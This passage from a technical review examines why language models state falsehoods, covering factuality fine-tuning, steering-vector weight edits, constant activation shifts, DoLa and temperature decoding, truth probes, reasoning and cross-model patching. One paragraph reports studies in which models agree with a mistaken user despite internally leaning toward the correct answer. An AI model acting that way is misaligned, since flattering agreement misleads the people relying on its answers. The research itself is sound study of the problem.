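Developers can also train directly for factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues sampled several biographies and medical answers from 7-billion-parameter Llama models and split each text into separate claims. One version of the method scored the claims against reference articles, and the other scored them by the model's own confidence, with no outside source. The researchers then paired the texts and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair.

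On people and medical topics that were not in the training data, the error rate was up to 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. Factuality improved whether or not the scoring used an outside source. Scoring without one is more informative here because its training signal contained no facts that the model lacked, so it could only teach the model to act on existing differences in confidence.

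The error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so it falls if the model learns to leave out doubtful claims, such as an uncertain date of birth in a biography. This makes the text more truthful and is useful to readers, but it is a change in which claims the model states.

Teaching a model new facts can make it less truthful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on correct answers, varying the share of questions that were new to it. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned.

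The model became less truthful overall even though its weights gained true facts. Every training answer was true, so the model wasn't copying falsehoods. Answering questions beyond its knowledge probably taught it to produce an answer whether or not it had one stored. Stopping training early avoided most of the decline, because by then the model had fitted few of the unfamiliar examples.

This might help explain why LoRA lost 10 points in Sun's tests of fifteen methods, although Sun did not check which training answers the model already knew. It also suggests that developers should consider what the model already knows, as well as whether the answers are true, when choosing fine-tuning data.

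### Writing a steering vector into particular weights

If truthfulness is partly a tendency, it may be possible to find the weights that control it without training. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector $v$, the mean difference between a layer's outputs during truthful and false answers. They use it to edit the output weights $W$ of individual attention heads and MLP neurons:

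$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The edit changes a component's output only along $v$. The size of the change depends on the input $h$ through $\hat k\cdot h$, which is proportional to $v\cdot Wh$, the component's original output along $v$. The edit therefore has the most effect on inputs for which that output was already large, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same amount for every input.

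The number $\lambda$ depends on $g$, the cosine between $v$ and the component's output for its average input:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\rho$ now limits the overall size of the edits and $\alpha$ controls how many components receive one. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, a head with $g=0.5$ gets $\lambda = 1$, and one with $g=-0.4$ gets $-0.5$, which weakens its contribution. A head with $g=0.2$ stays as it was.

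For truthfulness, most of the useful edits were to a small number of attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model, most of these edits were negative, so the method worked mainly by suppressing components. The group also adapted AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, to change one MLP layer, but this change had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. One might expect these results if facts depend mostly on MLP layers and the tendency to state them depends on attention. But a successful edit is no better evidence of location here than it was for ROME.

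| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA (%) | Average of three ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| Edited, answers labelled by QwQ-32B | 53.1 | 62.7 |
| Edited, answers labelled by Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6 | 66.3 |
| Edited, without the sparsity term | 57.9 | 0.0 |

The ability tests covered mathematics, programming and common sense. The first edit seems to make the model more truthful with some loss of ability, but the loss of ability disappears when a different model labels the answers used to compute $v$. The truthfulness scores of the two edited models differ by only about ten questions.

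In the last row, Sun and colleagues left out the term that restricts the edits to a few components. The resulting model failed every question in all three ability tests but had the highest TruthfulQA score. TruthfulQA measures whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. If each question had one false answer, guessing would score 50%. The original model would then have done worse than guessing, and destroying its preference for popular mistakes would be enough to raise its score. The successful edits may also have weakened this preference.

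Two results also support taking the gain seriously. The edited model kept most of its abilities, and its score on Expert-FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, rose from 41.5% to 54.2%, even though the vector came from TruthfulQA answers. The improvement on a second benchmark and the small number of edits make it unlikely that the method stored many new facts.

### Does the pretrained model already hold the capacity?

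Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, make a more general argument: pretraining supplies the expertise for most tasks, and adaptation only has to push the model into a state in which it uses that expertise. For each input $x$, they subtract the base model's hidden state from the adapted model's and split the difference into two parts,

$$F(x) = \bar F + \tilde F(x),$$

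where $\bar F$ is the average over all inputs and $\tilde F(x)$ is what varies. In LoRA adapters for 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant part accounted for 83% of the average squared length of $F$.

The constant part can make up a large share of $F$ without affecting the answer. If $F$ is $(3,1)$ for one question and $(3,-1)$ for another, the constant part is $(3,0)$, which has 90% of the squared length. It would still be irrelevant if the answer depended only on the second coordinate. Gröger and colleagues therefore tested each part separately. Keeping only the constant part of what each adapter adds preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the constant part preserved 61%, or up to 84% with other removal methods. So the constant part is usually enough, but it isn't always necessary.

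They then directly trained a constant shift, one vector per layer that is the same for every input. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about 40,000 trained parameters, while LoRA used 9.2 million.

If a constant shift makes a model answer new factual questions correctly, it has probably not taught the model those facts. The shift is the same for "What is the capital of Australia?" as for the same question about France, so any difference between the two answers has to come from the original weights. The success of ordinary fine-tuning could not support this conclusion as strongly.

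Published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B show that adaptation depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant shift raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science and expert questions, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached about 105 billion tokens. Once the model had learned an ability, a constant shift could bring it out at every later stage.

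But a constant shift can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained some shifts on arbitrary rules, such as a cipher that replaces the first letter of a word, and these did as well as LoRA. The base models could not have known the cipher, so the shifts must have stored it. A model might apply the rule to words it had not seen in training, because it had seen the letters. A test of whether a shift brings out facts the model already knew must use facts that appear nowhere in the shift's training data.

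Their tasks measured knowledge, reasoning and classification, and some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. For truthfulness, the closest test is still ITI, which also adds the same vectors for every question. Its small gains on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA probably came from facts already in the weights, because vectors computed from TruthfulQA answers are unlikely to contain the answers to other benchmarks' questions.

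## How much of the problem lies in decoding?

Training can lead a model to state facts already stored in its weights. A better rule for picking words might do the same without changing the weights. Greedy decoding, temperature sampling and repeated sampling only choose from the model's distribution, while layer-contrast decoding (DoLa) and proxy-tuning alter that distribution first. If most false answers come from how words are chosen from the unaltered distribution, a better rule should fix many of them.

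### Choosing from the model's distribution

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.45, the reverse of the earlier example. Greedy decoding is then right every time, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 55% of the time, although the logits are identical. At another temperature $T$, the probability of token $w$ becomes

$$p_w^{(T)} = \frac{p_w^{1/T}}{\sum_v p_v^{1/T}}.$$

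The table shows how often the model would answer "Canberra" under different decoding rules, if "Sydney" is the only alternative. In the last column, the model's answer is the most common one among 101 samples at temperature 1.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Greedy (%) | $T=0.3$ (%) | $T=1$ (%) | $T=2$ (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 66 | 55 | 53 | 84 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 45 | 47 | 16 |
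| 0.05 | 0 | <1 | 5 | 19 | <1 |

Greedy decoding always picks the answer that is ahead, even if the lead is small and the answer is false. If half of a model's questions looked like the top row of the table and half like the middle row, every decoding rule in the table would score 50%. A lower temperature therefore helps only if the true answer leads more often than it trails.

They usually do in a well-calibrated model, where an answer with probability $p$ is true in a share $p$ of cases. Greedy choice is then right with probability $\max_i p_i$ and sampling with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which can't be larger because

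$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i = \max_i p_i.$$

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and these match how often each answer is correct. Greedy decoding is then right 55% of the time and sampling 50.5%. Imitative falsehoods break the assumption, because the model consistently gives the popular mistake a higher probability. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy and low-temperature decoding among the causes of false statements, since they reinforce whatever associations the model has learned. It adds that each chosen token changes the later predictions, so an early error can spread.

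Temperature makes little difference when the prompt contains the text the answer should come from. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them. With 32,000 tokens of text, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1.

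The choice of decoding method matters more when a model has to recall obscure facts unaided. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) reports that greedy decoding answered 21.2% of its questions correctly, compared with 13.3% for a single sample at temperature 1. A developer who samples at temperature 1 could therefore gain a lot by switching to greedy decoding. But greedy decoding still gets almost four in five of these questions wrong, and those errors need another explanation.

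### How layer-contrast decoding works

Chuang and colleagues illustrate DoLa with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. In their example, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the higher layers. DoLa favours tokens that gain in this way. With invented numbers, it works as follows for each token:

1. The model computes its usual final distribution $q_N$. Suppose this gives "Seattle" 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40 and all other tokens 0.10.
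2. The method applies the output layer to several earlier states, as the logit lens does. Suppose layer 18 gives "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.10, and layer 26 gives them 0.50 and 0.30.
3. It selects the early layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,
$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,A),\qquad A=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$
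Counting all other tokens as one option, the divergence is 0.096 for layer 18 and 0.012 for layer 26, so the method selects layer 18.
4. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's. Here the cut-off is 0.05.
5. For the remaining tokens, it subtracts the early log probability from the final one. "Seattle" scores $\log(0.50/0.50)=0$ and "Olympia" scores $\log(0.40/0.10)=1.39$. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and greedy decoding now answers "Olympia".

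The cut-off stops DoLa from choosing nonsense. Without it, a stray token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 would be chosen over "Olympia", because its probability has grown a hundredfold. The cut-off also prevents DoLa from correcting a confident mistake. If the final layer gave "Seattle" 0.95 and "Olympia" 0.04, the cut-off would be 0.095, and only "Seattle" would remain.

Chuang and colleagues give examples of DoLa helping and doing harm. DoLa changed LLaMA-33B's answer about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed from July 4, 1776 to August 2, which is correct. On a question about the effects of red shoes, it replaced "I have no comment" with a false claim that they make it harder to hide.

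DoLa is only partly a decoding method. A pure decoding rule needs only the final logits, but DoLa also reads an intermediate state. Suppose two models both give "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.40 in their final distributions. In the selected early layer, both give "Seattle" 0.50, but the first gives "Olympia" 0.10 and the second gives it 0.50. DoLa answers "Olympia" for the first model and "Seattle" for the second, although any rule that used only the final distributions would treat them alike.

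One can also write the subtraction as a change to the activations. If $\tilde h_N$ and $\tilde h_M$ are the final and early states after normalisation, then

$$\log q_N(w)-\log q_M(w) = (\tilde h_N-\tilde h_M)\cdot U_w + \text{constant},$$

and the softmax removes the constant. Apart from the cut-off, DoLa is therefore the same as subtracting one activation vector from another just before the output layer. If it makes answers truer, that is evidence that the difference between the layers carries information about truth, and the final distribution alone may not contain that information.

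### Do later layers add facts or override them?

*Overthinking the Truth* reports cases where earlier layers are more factual than later ones, the reverse of what DoLa assumes. Its experiments gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of text classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. In GPT-J, predictions read from the early layers were about equally accurate whether the labels were correct or wrong. The accuracies diverged at around layers 13 to 14, after which accuracy fell if the labels were wrong.

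When the examples in GPT-J's prompt had wrong labels, switching off everything after layer 16 raised its accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the late attention heads worked almost as well (47.6%), but switching off only the late MLPs hardly helped (38.0%). The paper suggests that some late heads attend to similar examples in the prompt and copy their false labels. Removing five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over 14 datasets.

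Overriding in the late layers explains only part of the lost accuracy, even here. With correct labels, the full GPT-J was 65.5% accurate, so switching off the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost. Doing the same in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, gained less than a point. A prompt that consistently labels positive sentences "negative" could also be read as defining a new task, so the late layers may be applying the labels from the examples rather than losing the correct answer.

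If late layers override a correct answer, DoLa makes the error worse. Suppose an early layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.2, and the final layer gives them 0.3 and 0.6. DoLa scores each answer by the ratio of its final probability to its early one, which is 0.5 for "Canberra" and 3 for "Sydney", so it raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.86. Reading the answer from the early layer would work better.

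Newer studies find that late layers override correct answers in some models but not others. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B and found that, despite misleading labels, accuracy was nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11, but it fell to 0% by layer 14. Accuracy in the control condition also fell, to 49%, so the misleading labels probably don't account for the whole drop. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used prompts that invite a model to agree with a mistaken user. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B, the lean toward the correct answer peaked before the final layer and then fell by about half, while in Llama-3.1-70B it kept growing to the final layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that late layers also suppress correct answers when models count the letters in a word, so the effect isn't limited to misleading prompts.

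These failures belong under activations, because the true answer ranks first partway through the model but no longer ranks first in the final logits, before any decoding rule is applied.

### Layer contrast in other model families

The original DoLa experiments mostly used LLaMA models from early 2023. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using multiple-choice questions. For each model, they tried different ranges of early layers and different cut-offs, and reported the settings with the highest MC1 score on TruthfulQA. Most models gained nothing, even though choosing the settings this way favoured DoLa.

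| Model | MC1, before and after (%) | MC2, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 |

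FACTOR tests whether a model ranks a true continuation of a news text above false ones. Accuracy rose from 58% to 63% for Llama 1, fell from 51% to 48% for Pythia, and changed by at most one point for the other models. Pythia's improvement on TruthfulQA therefore didn't extend to FACTOR.

Da Silva and colleagues also found a fault in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had added up the differences in log probability over the tokens of each answer without first applying the softmax. These differences aren't proper log probabilities, so the total can favour an answer because of its length. With the softmax, the MC2 score of Llama 1 7B rose from 41% to 52%, not to 64% as first reported, so about half of the gain remains. The MC1 gain is unchanged.

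To explain the failures, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. An early layer therefore offers little useful contrast, because the result depends on small differences between two tiny probabilities. However, they also show this pattern in Llama 1 and Pythia, where DoLa did raise the TruthfulQA scores, so the pattern cannot fully explain the failures.

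The study didn't test free-form answers, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judge used to score them, so the free-form gain on LLaMA-7B could still be real. But Sun's controlled retest did score free-form answers, and it found no gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct either. DoLa's success seems to depend on how particular older models build up their predictions, so it is weak evidence that models in general hold truer answers than their usual decoding produces.

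### Answers that sampling never produces

Gekhman and colleagues' measurements of hidden knowledge test the decoding explanation more directly. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared how well different scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

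Two of the output-based scores used the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. A third was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every type of question, by a relative 40% on average. A gap of that size would mean, for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The average gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but 14% for Llama-3-8B.

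One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

The next table gives the average accuracy of the three models when different rules choose the answer.

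| Rule | Information used | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | output | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | output | 21.2 |
| Most common sampled answer | output | 22.0 |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | output | 22.3 |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | activations | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added | activations, answer key | 32.0 |
| Any correct answer among the samples | answer key | 44.3 |

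Greedy decoding got 78.8% of the questions wrong, and the best rule that used only the model's own output lowered that by about one percentage point. So on these questions, very little of the problem lies in how decoding selects from the model's distribution.

The 44.3% in the last row is weak evidence that decoding causes much of the problem. A correct answer appeared somewhere in the 1,000 samples for twice as many questions as greedy decoding got right, but picking it out required the answer key. With that many attempts, a model can also hit on the name of a record label by guessing.

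The step from 23.7% to 32.0% is the strongest evidence against a pure decoding explanation. It comes from questions where the probe would have chosen the correct answer, but that answer never appeared in the samples. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between it and the leading answer but can't reverse their order. If "BMW" has a probability of 0.76 and the true answer 0.003, "BMW" is 253 times as likely at temperature 1 and still 16 times as likely at temperature 2. Many false answers are just as improbable as the true one, so a decoding rule can't single out the true one from the output probabilities, and the information that does so comes from the activations.

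Gekhman and colleagues also used a stricter count, which included only these cases where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01. These cases still made up 7.2% of the questions.

### How hidden is hidden knowledge?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. In its experiments, models judged claims as valid or invalid. The difference between their logits for "yes" and "no" ranked the claims well without any training, scoring between 0.887 and 0.980. A probe added 0.076 to the score for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

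The models still answered badly because the margin was too high for nearly every claim. Suppose it is 3 for true claims and 1 for false ones. The model says "yes" to both because both margins are above zero, but subtracting 2 from every margin makes all its answers correct. The decoding rule can be changed to include this subtraction, so the decoding explanation fits this case very well.

A constant shift in the scores doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, and subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a ranking unchanged. Their "True" score is also similar to the yes-no margin, and it still did worse than the probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that when models generated answers freely, ten surface features of the answers predicted correctness on new data as well as probes did, or better. This could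 also matter for *Inside-Out*, since a probe that has learned which answers look correct could rank some unfamiliar ones correctly even if the model hasn't stored the relevant facts.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether probes detect something specific to a model by predicting whether its answers were correct from either its own activations or another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Probes therefore probably detect some things that aren't specific to the model, such as a question's difficulty. This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, which ranks several answers to the same question, because difficulty alone can't rank them.

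Methods other than probes may also elicit hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that it consists of facts a model can recall only in the right context. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions, such as which club a band first played at, and 74% when asked the reverse, such as which band first played at that club. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, which could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

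Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the unpopular ones. All of these answers were sampled at temperature 1, so a different decoding rule might change the totals, but it wouldn't explain why the gap is so much wider for recall than for encoding.

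### Sorting errors by repeated attempts

Sadeghi and Becker used repeated attempts to separate errors that a different decoding choice might fix from the rest. They asked the three models from their steering tests 4,000 questions from PopQA and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question. The figures below are for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order.

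| Greedy answer is wrong and | Questions | Effect of steering toward "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| at least one sample is correct | 71, 33, 35 | 11%, 3% and 3% became correct |
| no sample is correct, and at most two repeat the error (uncertain) | 180, 123, 328 | abstention rose by 44, 30 and 18 points |
| no sample is correct, and at least four repeat the error (confident) | 259, 83, 576 | abstention rose by 5, 4 and 2 points |

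The decoding explanation fits the top row best, and that row contains at most 14% of the wrong answers for Llama and Qwen and 4% for Gemma. A true answer with a probability of 0.15 is missing from all five samples 44% of the time, so the test overlooks many weaker candidates. But an answer with a probability of 0.45 is missing only 5% of the time, so near-ties like the one between "Sydney" and "Canberra" must be a small minority of these errors. The models also declined to answer 57–78% of the questions, and the test gives little evidence of what they would have guessed.

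The steering vector was the mean difference between activations on questions the models never answered correctly and questions they answered correctly at least once. Steering with it made the models much more likely to abstain where they had been wrong and uncertain, but had little effect where they had been wrong and confident. A random direction with the same side effects raised abstention on the uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

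Steering rarely replaced an error with the truth, even when the true answer had appeared among the samples. A random direction corrected about as many of those errors (6%, 6% and 9%). With 33 to 71 questions per model, though, one or two answers can shift these figures noticeably. Sadeghi and Becker think the corrections came from slight pushes to answers that were nearly tied. The vector seems to carry information about whether the model is likely to be right, which is enough to prompt an "I don't know" but not to supply the correct answer.

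### Prompts and written reasoning

Written reasoning, as in chain-of-thought prompting, isn't purely a decoding change, because the answer depends on what the model has already written. If it writes a passage $c$ before answering question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ becomes

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_c P(c\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,c).$$

The decoding rule affects which passage $c$ the model writes. That passage changes the activations from which the model computes its answer, just as extra text in the user's prompt would. A different prompt or a written chain of reasoning can therefore give "Canberra" a high probability even when the original question gave it almost none, something greedy choice and temperature can't do.

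Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning does more than make already likely answers more likely. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off, sampled up to 100 answers to each question, and measured how often at least one was correct. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often grew as the number of samples increased, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer.

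About 90% of the questions in that set require only one fact, so they need little step-by-step reasoning. To see what the extra text contributed, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, which has simple questions about people and things, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Using the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, even if the text is meaningless. Performance on the SimpleQA questions declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

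The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one, Birendra, after listing the kings. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when the researchers put the first nine kings in the prompt, but not when they used filler of the same length. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped more than filler, even after the researchers removed any statement that gave away the answer.

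Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they hadn't encoded. In models trained to reason, reasoning also made repeated answers to the same question more consistently correct, which counts against the idea that it only produces more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. The size of the benefit depends on what a model already does by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons, to think step by step raised its recall by only 1.1 to 1.3 points.

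A model's answer depends on the reasoning it has already generated, so a false statement in that reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, 41.4% of answers to the SimpleQA questions were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Keeping only the samples whose reasoning contained all correct facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. They checked the facts with a model that could search the web, so this selection relied on information from outside the original model.

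## Which internal measurements would separate the three explanations?

The experiments on probes, steering, training and decoding used different models and different questions, so we can't combine their results to explain any single model. A direct test needs a fixed set of questions and two versions of the same model, an old one and a new one that gives more true answers. Suppose the old version says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the new one says Canberra. Six measurements would narrow down what changed. Researchers have published versions of most of them, though usually for abilities other than truthfulness.

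| Measurement | The old weights lacked the facts | The old model had a truth signal but didn't use it | Decoding lost the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the decoding rule | No rule brings out the true answers | Few true answers appear | A better rule closes most of the gap |
| Read each layer of the old model | Nothing separates true from false better than guessing | The true answer is readable in some layers but falls behind later | The true answer still has a high probability at the end |
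| Patch the new model's activations into the old one | Works, but only with activations from the same question | Works, even with a shift averaged over other questions | Little effect |
| Exchange weights between the models | Works only for the facts that the exchanged weights store | A small set of weights helps on unrelated topics | Little effect |
| Remove the truth direction from the new model | Much of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains |
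| Retrain the old model on some of the missing facts | Untrained facts stay missing | Untrained facts return | Untrained facts return, but a better rule had already brought them out |

These are tendencies, because a model can fail for different reasons on different questions. A tester should therefore record the results for each question as well as the average. Patching and weight exchange can both succeed whether or not the old model stored the facts, so the tester needs the other measurements to interpret their results.

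### Vary only the decoding rule

The tester keeps the weights and the prompt fixed and records the probability of the true answer before applying any decoding rule. She adds up the probabilities of its different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "The city of Canberra", or estimates the total by sampling. She then counts the true answers under greedy decoding, several temperatures and a majority vote. The repeated-sampling results on obscure facts suggest that these rules will usually recover few true answers.

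If a developer changed the weights and the decoding rule in the same update, the tester needs to test all four combinations of weights and rule. Suppose the old weights score 40% with the old rule and 45% with the new one, and the new weights score 64% and 70%. The new rule adds 5 or 6 points, and the new weights add 24 or 25.

Training can also have the same effect as a change of temperature. Some neurons in the last MLP add a vector that lengthens the residual stream but hardly changes the logits relative to each other. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. Du and colleagues compared these "entropy neurons" in base and post-trained models. They chose ten neurons per model that had large weights and little effect on the ranking of the tokens. The two sets largely overlapped, so these neurons could not explain why the models differed in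 confidence.

When training makes a model more truthful, a simpler check is to look for a single temperature at which the old model's probabilities match the new model's. If there is one, changing the old model's temperature would have had the same effect as the training.

### Read every layer

Next, the tester trains a probe at each layer of the old model and applies it to both models, using the same candidate answers. She includes the controls that any truth probe needs: unfamiliar question types, a classifier given only the words, and an output-based score fitted to the same labels. She also trains a probe on shuffled labels to measure chance performance, and applies the logit lens at each layer.

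Suppose the probe ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" from layer 12 onward in both models, but the logit lens puts "Canberra" ahead only in the new model, starting at layer 20. Training probably changed how the later layers use a signal that already existed. If the probe works only in the new model, training may have added the fact or made an existing fact easier to read.

A blank logit lens reading is hard to interpret. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even when the lens cannot decode them. These vectors make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, when added to its activations. The old model could therefore hold usable information about Canberra that the lens doesn't show.

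### Patch activations from the new model into the old one

Unlike the patching described so far, cross-model patching uses the same input in both models and copies activations from one model into the other. If $A$ is the share of true answers, the recovered share of the gain is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}.$$

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study how models keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

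The researchers first found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that reproduced its 66% accuracy with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages. The same 72 heads scored 72–73% in the two arithmetic models. Random sets of heads scored about zero, below the 14% expected from guessing. They are a weak comparison because keeping only those heads probably stopped the model from naming any of the objects.

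Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. Copying those of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism, although the circuits they found separately in the arithmetic models were larger, with 175 heads.

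The result for the position heads is more informative because the name-fetching heads write almost directly to the logits, which makes copying their output close to copying the answer.

The same problem affects any patch near the end of a model. If the two models share an unembedding matrix, copying the final state always transfers the whole gain, because it amounts to the "oracle" shift that Adila and colleagues describe. At every earlier layer, a complete patch is exactly equivalent to a weight exchange. The layers above layer $l$ receive only the residual stream at layer $l$, so copying that stream at every position, including those of newly generated tokens, gives the same outputs as replacing all the old model's weights up to layer $l$ with the new ones. To learn more, the tester has to patch one layer at a time, report the results for every layer, and try smaller patches at particular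 positions or along particular directions.

Reporting only the best layer can make the effect look much more general than it is. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used patching to transfer a task from one prompt template to another. For Llama-3.1's base model, the mean recovery was 0.275, but the median over all cases and layers was only 0.067.

A small patch can also miss the change. Adila and colleagues found that MLP outputs accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a block's total output, so a patch restricted to the MLP leaves out much of what the block passes on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain Fourier planes, which describe a periodic structure in the activations, raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the directions along which the two models' activations differed most raised it to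 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Testing only the Fourier planes would have led to the wrong conclusion that the activations did not carry the gain, and a patch along a single truth direction could mislead in the same way.

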